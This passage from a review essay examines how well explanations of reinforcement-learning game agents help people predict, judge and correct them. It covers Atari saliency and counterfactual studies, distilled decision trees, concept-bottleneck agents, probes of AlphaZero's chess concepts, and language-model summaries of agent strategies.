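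The closest study of Atari networks is Norton's *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Norton fixed the agents' convolutional layers at random weights and trained only the layers after them. The first trained layer had 64 units, of which only 1 to 3 were active in deterministic Pong, 5 to 11 in Pong with sticky actions, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. When the convolutional layers were trained too, 55 to 64 units were active under matched conditions.

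Removing the active units reduced the agents to random play. This was almost bound to happen, because the later layers receive information about the screen only through those units. Even so, the finding is useful because five units are much easier to study than 64. Researchers would still have to find out what each unit responds to and how it affects the joystick.

Losing the layout of the screen is a bigger obstacle to reading a network than its size. The original DQN for Breakout has only about half as many weights as the Sokoban network, but its last hidden layer doesn't keep that layout, so there is no grid there to draw arrows on.

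Probes are also harder to interpret in a deterministic game. In Sokoban, the agent faces a new level each time, so activity that predicts a push 50 steps ahead must reflect that particular board. If an Atari game always unfolds in the same way, any activity that tracks elapsed time also predicts the agent's later moves. A probe could then seem to find a plan in a network that only encodes its position in a routine.

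## Do explanations help people predict, judge and correct an agent?

Most people who rely on an agent will watch it play, perhaps with an explanation prepared by someone else, rather than trace its internal computations as researchers did for the Sokoban network. Watching alone can mislead them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an Amidar agent that seemed to hide until enemies had passed, or to dodge into nearby passages. An observer could easily credit it with complex tactics, but such agents were very brittle when the game differed from the version they trained on.

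Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by giving people a task with a known answer, such as predicting the agent's next move or picking out a faulty agent, and comparing how well they do with and without the explanation.

### Finding the flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues did this with the agents that could copy an expert's moves from hint pixels. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that had learned to use the hints and one that had not, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

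| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent without useful hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that copied hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7 percent of the students thought the copying agent relied on the ball, and afterwards the same share said it relied mainly on the hint pixels. But every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second viewing. The copying agent's fault was also unusually easy to show on a map, yet eight students still preferred that agent after seeing the maps.

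In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) used a subtler fault by training a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people could not reliably tell the two apart by watching. The researchers explained the agents with counterfactual frames, which are versions of the current screen changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, an agent moving left and shooting might move right if one particular alien were missing.

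The method produces these frames as follows:

1. One network, the encoder, compresses the current screen into a short list of numbers. Its training removes any information that would reveal the agent's next action.
2. Another network, the generator, learns to redraw the screen from this list and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities because the list no longer contains that information.
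3. To explain a move, the method shifts the agent's internal activity toward a different action and gives the resulting probabilities to the generator.
4. The generator draws the new screen, and the method highlights the pixels that have changed.

The new screen is the generator's estimate and can be wrong. In one Seaquest example, the generator drew two submarines, although no training screen contained two. Thirty people rated how real Space Invaders frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Generated frames averaged 4.00, and frames from the actual game averaged 4.97.

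For the main study, the researchers recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. They played Space Invaders for five minutes and watched each agent play a full game. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After studying ten explanations for each agent, they answered again. Half of them saw generated frames, and the rest saw real frames chosen from 25 million recorded ones for having similar internal activity but a different action.

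| Correct answers | Generated frames | Recorded frames |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent, before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Flawed agent, after | 90% | 47% |
| Flawed agent and its flaw, before | 0% | 0% |
| Flawed agent and its flaw, after | 60% | 17% |

A person who guessed both answers would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so the recorded frames helped very little, if at all. The drop from 63 to 47 percent with these frames (from 19 people to 14) may be due to chance. All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who had just picked the wrong agent, so both methods would have looked successful if Olson and colleagues had asked only for opinions.

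The recorded frames were realistic, but they often differed from the current screen in many ways, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. The generated frames contained a much clearer clue, because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's frames. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows the same clue in examples from two methods, neither of which moved the ship for a flawed agent of this kind, though both sometimes moved it for a normal one.

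The participants had an easier task than someone inspecting a new agent, since they knew that one agent had a fault and chose from four possibilities. They also saw a chart that tallied their own earlier answers, and several said it had influenced them. The result is still good evidence that counterfactual frames can help non-experts find a fault they miss when they only watch the agent.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

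Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars, which divide a Q-value by type of reward. Their agent used a separate network for each type c, and its overall Q-value was the sum of their outputs:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the agent expects +120 for destroying an enemy fort and −40 for later damage to friendly forts, a total of 80. It expects +70 for attacking a city instead, with no such damage. A single Q-value for each option would show only that the agent prefers the fort, 80 to 70. The separate bars also show that it expects this choice to bring more harm to its own side. The agent adds up these same numbers to make its choice, so the bars accurately show the comparison. They don't explain how the networks arrived at the numbers, and researchers have to design the agent to estimate each component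 separately before training it.

The 124 participants, who had not studied AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

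Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The two kinds of explanation seemed to help people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. All 8 people who spotted an error in the agent's forecasts had seen reward bars. The agent expected large penalties for attacking its own side, although it almost never did so. It had learned its forecasts while it was still making random moves, some of which hit friendly forts, so the forecasts included those mistakes.

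The explanations did not make people better at predicting the agent. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At one decision point, 77 percent of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly object. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with no explanation could use a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy," while some people with both tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

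The participants had to predict each move before seeing its explanation, so they could only use what they had learned from earlier decisions. People can easily see from the bars that an agent maximizes its future score, but to predict its choice they also have to estimate which of four options it values most, and this can depend on small differences in the objects' health.

Iyer and colleagues also found that people predicted a Pacman agent's moves no better with object saliency maps than with ordinary screenshots, even though they could match the maps to the right game situations. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction task partly because people in earlier research had sometimes done worse than random guessing, even with explanations. Game-playing agents can succeed in ways that make little sense to humans.

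### Choosing which moments to show

A viewer can learn little about an agent from a video in which nothing important happens. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues therefore tested summaries of key moments, alone and combined with saliency maps. Their program measured a state's importance as VIPER does, by the gap between its best and worst Q-values. It picked five important moments that were not too similar and showed each with a few steps before and after. For comparison, other participants saw five random moments.

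The study used three Pacman agents, and the researchers knew each agent's aims because they had set its rewards. One received the normal rewards, one got points only for power pills (which let Pacman eat ghosts), and one had an extra penalty for being caught. The 133 participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also judged which agent in each of the three possible pairs played better. The satisfaction ratings in the table are for the first task.

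| Summary | Better agent identified | Score for choosing objects | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random moments with saliency | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Key moments | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Key moments with saliency | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Random moments were almost useless for identifying the better agent, as people who saw them were right close to half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Key moments significantly improved people's choice of objects and their satisfaction. They also helped people compare agents, but this difference was significant only among those who saw no saliency maps.

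Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these measures. Participants wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies when they saw key moments with maps (average score 2.13, compared with 1.50 without maps), but this difference could be due to chance. Participants did not mention the maps in most of the reasons they gave for their answers.

In pilot tests, a few participants also misread the maps. They thought an agent was good because its map was bright in many places, which they took to mean that it was considering more information. That agent had not yet learned what mattered. The maps also had a weakness that a clearer display would not fix. When Huber and colleagues randomized the network's weights, they found that the maps reflected its final layers poorly and hardly distinguished one action from another.

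Generated frames and key moments, the two explanations that most improved people's judgments, both show what the agent does, or would do, in a situation chosen to be informative. With a saliency map, the viewer has to infer the behavior. This may be why saliency maps helped with the hint pixels, where viewers only needed to know the location, but had little effect in the Pacman studies.

### A tree that people can follow

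*ReShap* instead tests people on readable copies of the agent. A convolutional network turns four stacked Atari frames into 16 numbers. The researchers record these numbers and the agent's actions over 1,000 games, then fit a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to predict the actions from the numbers.

The trees played about as well as the PPO and DQN agents they copied. Their scores were almost the same in Ms. Pac-Man, and in Road Runner they earned 102.7 and 98.9 percent of the originals' scores. Linear regression did much worse because it treats action numbers as quantities, although they are only labels. In one example, it calculated 6.76 and rounded this to action 7. In Road Runner, which has 18 actions, its score was close to zero.

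Fidelity was also high in at least part of the Ms. Pac-Man tree for PPO. One branch covers 76,141 of the recorded states, and the network chose the same action as the tree in 99.7 percent of them. To reach this branch, a reader checks three conditions:

```
Feature 13 is above 0.81
Feature 7 is at most 1.97
Feature 11 is at most 20.08
→ action 7
```

The conditions are easy to check, but the features have no names, and the tree doesn't connect them to ghosts or pellets. A language model turned the path into sentences, but these only repeated that the features were above or below their thresholds. The tree also leaves out the convolutional network that calculates the features, which does most of the interpretation of the screen.

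In the human study, 50 people used this kind of tree to work out the action in each of four Ms. Pac-Man situations, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study had no comparison group. The published questions also don't match the published tree, so it is unclear how participants could have found the right answers. The questions give values for Features 2, 4 and 12, such as 15,111.683 for Feature 12, whereas the tree begins with Feature 13 and uses much smaller numbers.

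*ReShap* concludes that its policies preserve human comprehensibility and trust. But people could answer every question correctly just by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing that the numbers came from a game. Their trust ratings don't show understanding either, since some Space Invaders participants called misleading frames useful. In a better test, people would predict the original agent's move from a screen they had not seen before, with and without the tree.

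### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure the policy instead. They may count the nodes in a tree, the lines in a program, or the different concepts the policy uses, such as "distance to the ball."

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that apply to any kind of policy. The time to calculate one action is a proxy for the effort of working through a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ a lot for a decision tree, because each decision follows only one path through it.

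The researchers first rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each calculation spelled out. Otherwise, software libraries hide the differences, and a small tree takes about as long to run as a large one. This is one of their policies for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill:

```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
none  = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
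right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054

take the action with the largest number
```

They applied the method to roughly 40,000 policies copied from networks: linear formulas like this one, two kinds of decision tree, and small neural networks. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but when measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The kind of policy that best combined readability with a high score depended on the task. It was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. No copy solved Seaquest, where the input has 180 numbers.

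Kohler and colleagues support their measures by citing earlier user studies that also found trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies tested models that classify data, and they compared whole families of models. Nobody checked whether people were better at predicting the particular policies that scored well.

The MountainCar policy is short and fast, but its strategy isn't obvious from its formulas. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a velocity of −0.02 gives 0.71 for left, −0.98 for no push and 0.27 for right, so the car pushes left. A velocity of +0.02 gives −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. There, at least, the policy amounts to pushing the way the car is already moving. A person who knows this can predict the car's behavior much more easily than one who has only the formulas, but measures of the program's length and speed wouldn't reflect the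 difference, because the program is the same.

Feature names don't affect running time either. The three conditions from *ReShap* would count as very readable by running time, size or number of features. Replacing "Feature 13" with "distance to the nearest ghost," if that were accurate, would make the program a little longer and far easier to understand. These measures help find policies that are too large to read, but a good result doesn't mean that people will understand the policy.

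### Correcting an agent

The best-known case of an explanation that led to a correction is in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues built successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which have to pass all their information through concepts that people can read. A SCoBot works in stages:

1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
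3. The policy chooses an action using only these concepts.
4. The researchers extract a decision tree from the policy to show which concepts led to each action.

In every game tested, SCoBots were competitive with ordinary deep agents, so the bottleneck did not prevent good play. In Pong, the tree unexpectedly showed that the agent based its move on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, not on the distance to the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball and may be a more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

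When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the SCoBots failed just as the ordinary networks had, but this time the researchers had learned from the tree exactly what to hide.

The bottleneck also made the correction simple. The researchers removed the opponent from the objects the agent could use and retrained the agent, so it had to learn to follow the ball. In an ordinary network, they would have had to find every place where information about the opponent affected the move. With an editable tree, a person can make a similar correction by replacing one variable, without retraining.

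Experts who knew how Pong should be played made these corrections. The corrections show that a readable policy can make a fault easy to find and fix, but not that most people could find and fix it. Nor could people tell from the tree alone that the rule was a fault. The agent won ordinary games by following the opponent, and someone had to realize that this would stop working if the opponent behaved differently.

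Agents take such shortcuts in other games too. In 2025, Delfosse and another group of colleagues reported that agents often do worse when someone makes a game simpler. People tend to assume that an agent that can play the full game can also play an easier version. A Pong opponent that stands still after returning the ball would be easier for a human to beat, but a policy that infers the ball's path from the opponent's paddle loses that information.

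Explanations drawn only from an agent's ordinary play may never include the situation in which it fails. The Amidar researchers therefore also showed users how the agent would perform in altered games. They added passages to the maze, filled in passages as if the player had already covered them, or moved the player elsewhere. Displays like these let a viewer see whether an agent that seems to be hiding from enemies still does so when the maze changes.

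## How much of a strong agent's strategy can people put into words?

Some strategies can be described in a sentence. The evolved Kung-Fu Master program, for example, mostly repeats a crouching punch. Other strategies might need a long list of cases, like the decision trees with thousands of questions. A strategy could also rest on ideas that people don't have, in which case nobody could describe it yet, even if the description would be short.

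Chess is the best game for studying how much of a strong agent's strategy people can put into words. Chess players have spent centuries naming patterns such as forks, pins and passed pawns, while Atari players have no comparable vocabulary. Computers also now play chess far better than any human.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search uses both to explore continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up human ideas by copying human games.

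McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, but not in its search. Each concept was a piece of code that calculates a number from a position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million training steps.

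Many concepts were hard to read from the raw board or an untrained network, but much easier to read after about 32,000 training steps. Probe accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then leveled off. An earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that a probe could account for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead before the search begins.

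The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the network's estimate of the outcome from a few human concepts. The weights in this formula changed as training went on:

| Training steps | Change in the formula |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of each side's pieces) and space first get a measurable weight |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility get a measurable weight |
| 32,000 and later | The weights of these three concepts rise substantially |
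| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those that human players use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described the same development in words. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He concluded that the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it evaluated material poorly in complex positions, and that the version from 64,000 steps improved mainly by handling king safety better. A sentence can therefore capture much of why one version beats another, at least early in training. Describing such a difference is much easier than describing everything the stronger version does.

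Some concepts were hard to read from the network's activity at any point. The score for the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop was low even at its peak, and the scores for a few other concepts stayed near zero. Most of these concerned pawns. The method may partly explain this, because the researchers restricted each probe to a small part of the network's activity, and information about pawns is spread over many squares.

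Late in training, probes for Stockfish's measures of threats and material became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers as it got stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a very different network, a grandmaster-level transformer with 270 million weights. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent.

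Strong networks may still use human ideas even when a linear probe can't find them in the later layers. Those layers may have used the information and discarded it, or may store it in a form that the probe can't read. The 2021 version of the AlphaZero paper mentions both possibilities.

Probes find only the concepts that researchers look for, so even many successful probes would not show how much of the strategy consists of human concepts. When McGrath and colleagues broke down the network's activity without naming any concepts first, most of the components they found in the later layers remained unexplained.

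### Teaching grandmasters ideas that have no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unexplained part. They represented a concept as a list of weights on the network's activity, like a probe, but without a human label to train on. AlphaZero's search supplied the training signal instead:

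1. Find a position where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. Run the search and record the line of play it prefers, along with some worse lines.
3. Find a list of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the worse lines at each step.

For example, suppose the activity is (2, 1, 4) after the preferred move and (2, 3, 1) after a worse one. The weights (0, 0, 1) fit because they give the preferred move a higher score, 4 against 1. The weights (0, −1, 0) also fit, with scores of −1 and −3. If the activity one step later is (1, 5, 3) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 2) in the worse one, only (0, 0, 1) still fits. In the real network, each list of weights has thousands of entries, and comparisons at many steps narrow down the candidates.

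A list of weights that fits one position may be useless in others, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether the concept could be taught. They searched for other positions where the same weights favored AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned these moves faster from examples of the concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

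The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on games between human grandmasters, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the same number of patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters. The filter measures novelty only indirectly, since a grandmaster may have had an idea that rarely shows up in recorded games.

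Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
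|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. All four players improved, but with only four puzzles per test, one unusually easy puzzle could account for the gain on a concept. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The tests on student networks included a comparison with random positions that would help to rule this out, but the tests on grandmasters did not. A second group of players could have served as a comparison by studying equally surprising positions unrelated to the concepts.

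Nobody ever described the concepts to the players in words. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and one of their puzzles shows why. White has a natural move, bishop to e3, but AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. Later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

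A strong player can follow this explanation of a single position, but the general concept is much vaguer. The researchers describe it as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description fits many good chess moves and wouldn't lead anyone to bishop g5. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. If the gain is real, people can learn part of a strategy from examples before anyone can put it into words.

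### Tactics written as rules

Known tactics are much easier to state. In the same paper as their Karel experiments, Krishnan and colleagues represent chess tactics as logical rules. They illustrate the format with the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once:

```
Move a piece from square A to square B if, after the move,
    the piece on B attacks an opposing piece on square C, and
    the piece on B attacks an opposing piece on square D, and
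    C and D are different squares.
```

The researchers wrote this rule from the chess literature. It defines a fork precisely, but a player who always followed it would lose a lot of pieces, because it doesn't check whether the opponent can capture the piece on B. We could add that condition, then an exception for captures that allow checkmate and another for forks of two well-defended pawns. A rule for when to play a fork may therefore not fit in a sentence, even though the definition does.

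Krishnan and colleagues also had a program learn rules from 1,297 moves by beginners in online games. It searched for combinations of conditions that matched moves the beginners had made and excluded moves they had not. On 100 further moves, the researchers measured how often each rule applied and used chess engines to measure how far its suggestions were from the beginner's move. When they used Stockfish 14, the rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. They don't claim this for the other engine, Maia-1600.

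Random play is a very low standard, and the players were beginners. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect rules of this kind to capture strong play, though a larger set of examples or a richer vocabulary might help. The researchers have not yet tested whether the rules are interpretable or improve anyone's play, but they plan to.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can easily draft a description of any agent in ordinary English, but checking whether the description is true is harder.

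In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to describe the strategies of seven agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Ordinary code translated what each agent saw and did into text, and GPT-4 Turbo summarized the agent's strategy from a record of 50 episodes. One agent could see only the 3-by-3 area around it. According to the summary, this agent follows the wall on its right, going forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning.

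Six graduate students who research reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered about 81 percent of the experts' points, and the experts accepted about 82 percent of the model's points, with half credit for partial matches. All the experts rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls." Nobody could have confirmed this from a video, since it concerns what happens inside the network, which the model had no access to either.

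In a study with 192 participants, 75.5 percent thought a text summary was better than a video of key moments for understanding the agent's overall behavior. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, those with the text did no better than those with the video. For the short-sighted agent, those with the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

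A stricter check is to use the description to predict the agent's behavior. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distill the agent into a decision tree. They then ask a language model to explain each move, giving it only the questions along the tree's path to that move. Their main test was a rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents either explore every room before doing anything else ("Search" mode) or deal with rubble and victims as they find them ("Rescue" mode).

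The researchers had written these modes by hand, so they knew the right explanation. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy from the tree's path, and how often it predicted the next action when given the path, recorded examples of play, or neither. Each figure comes from 20 game states. In an "ambiguous" state, the agent's current move would fit either mode.

| Mode and type of goal | Strategy correct, with path | Next action correct, with path | With recorded play | With neither |
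|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 70% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Search, long-term | 90% | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, short-term | 100% | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 90% | 5% | 30% |

The path helped most in Search mode, where the agents walk past rubble that a sensible rescuer would clear. Without it, the language model probably described what a sensible agent would do. In the second row, though, the model identified the strategy every time but predicted only 40 percent of the next actions correctly, fewer than it did with no information about the agent's behavior.

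In a further study, people who read these explanations predicted the agent's actions more accurately than people who read explanations from the other methods. Most explanations in earlier experiments did less well. However, participants had trouble spotting false statements in the explanations. The strategies in the rescue game also began as short rules, so the experiment shows that a language model can recover a simple strategy when there is one, but not whether a trained network has one.

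In a famous game such as Pacman, a language model can explain a move correctly without knowing how the agent behaves. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared GPT-4's explanations with the known reasons for each move. It ranked those written without any information about the agent's behavior as the most correct in 40 percent of cases, and those based on the tree in 32 percent. GPT-4 had presumably read a great deal about Pacman, so a generic account of good play was often right. An agent with an unusual strategy would be a much better test of whether explanations describe the agent itself.

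### Is there a short description to find?

One view is that good play has a compact description that better tools will find. AlphaZero's network has over 20 million weights, while chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. The network can't store an answer for each position, so it must rely on regularities that many positions share. People already knew some of these regularities, such as the relative values of the pieces, although the network had never seen a human game. The teaching experiments also fit this view. A small set of examples taught a student network a concept as well as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have.

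The opposing view is that much of a strong player's skill is many small adjustments, so any short account leaves out what makes the player strong. Twenty million numbers would fill thousands of pages, even though they are few compared with 10⁴⁰ positions. In the bishop puzzle, one pawn's position decides whether the queen sacrifice wins or loses. A principle such as "exposed kings justify sacrifices" is true and short, but applying it requires judging how exposed the king is, which may depend on hundreds of such details.

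The Breakout program that a coding agent wrote gives both views some support. Moving the paddle to where the ball will land earned 387 of a possible 864 points, so a one-sentence description misses more than half the score. But the whole policy still fits on a page. In the Karel mazes, "follow the right-hand wall" describes almost the whole strategy, so how much a short description can capture depends on the game.

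The answer also depends on what the description is for. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the versions' replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two versions gave the pawn move a6 a probability of over 85 percent, and the other two gave the knight move Nf6 about 90 percent. Human experts consider these replies about equally good. A guide to playing as well as AlphaZero can therefore be shorter than a faithful description of one version, because it can leave out which reply that version prefers.

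A description of a strategy is useful to people only if it is short and requires no more calculation than they can do. "Examine a huge number of continuations and choose the most promising" is a short, accurate description of AlphaZero's search, but no person could play by it. AlphaZero's strength depends partly on this search, so even someone who learned all of its network's concepts would probably play worse than the full system.

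A single failed attempt can't refute either view, because a better tool might turn up, and a short description that succeeds might still be missing something. Researchers could test the disagreement by limiting the length of a description and measuring how well people play with it. For AlphaZero's concepts, one group of strong players could study a written paragraph, a second group the example positions, and a third group unrelated positions of similar difficulty. If the examples helped much more than the paragraph, people would be able to learn the concept but not yet put it into words.
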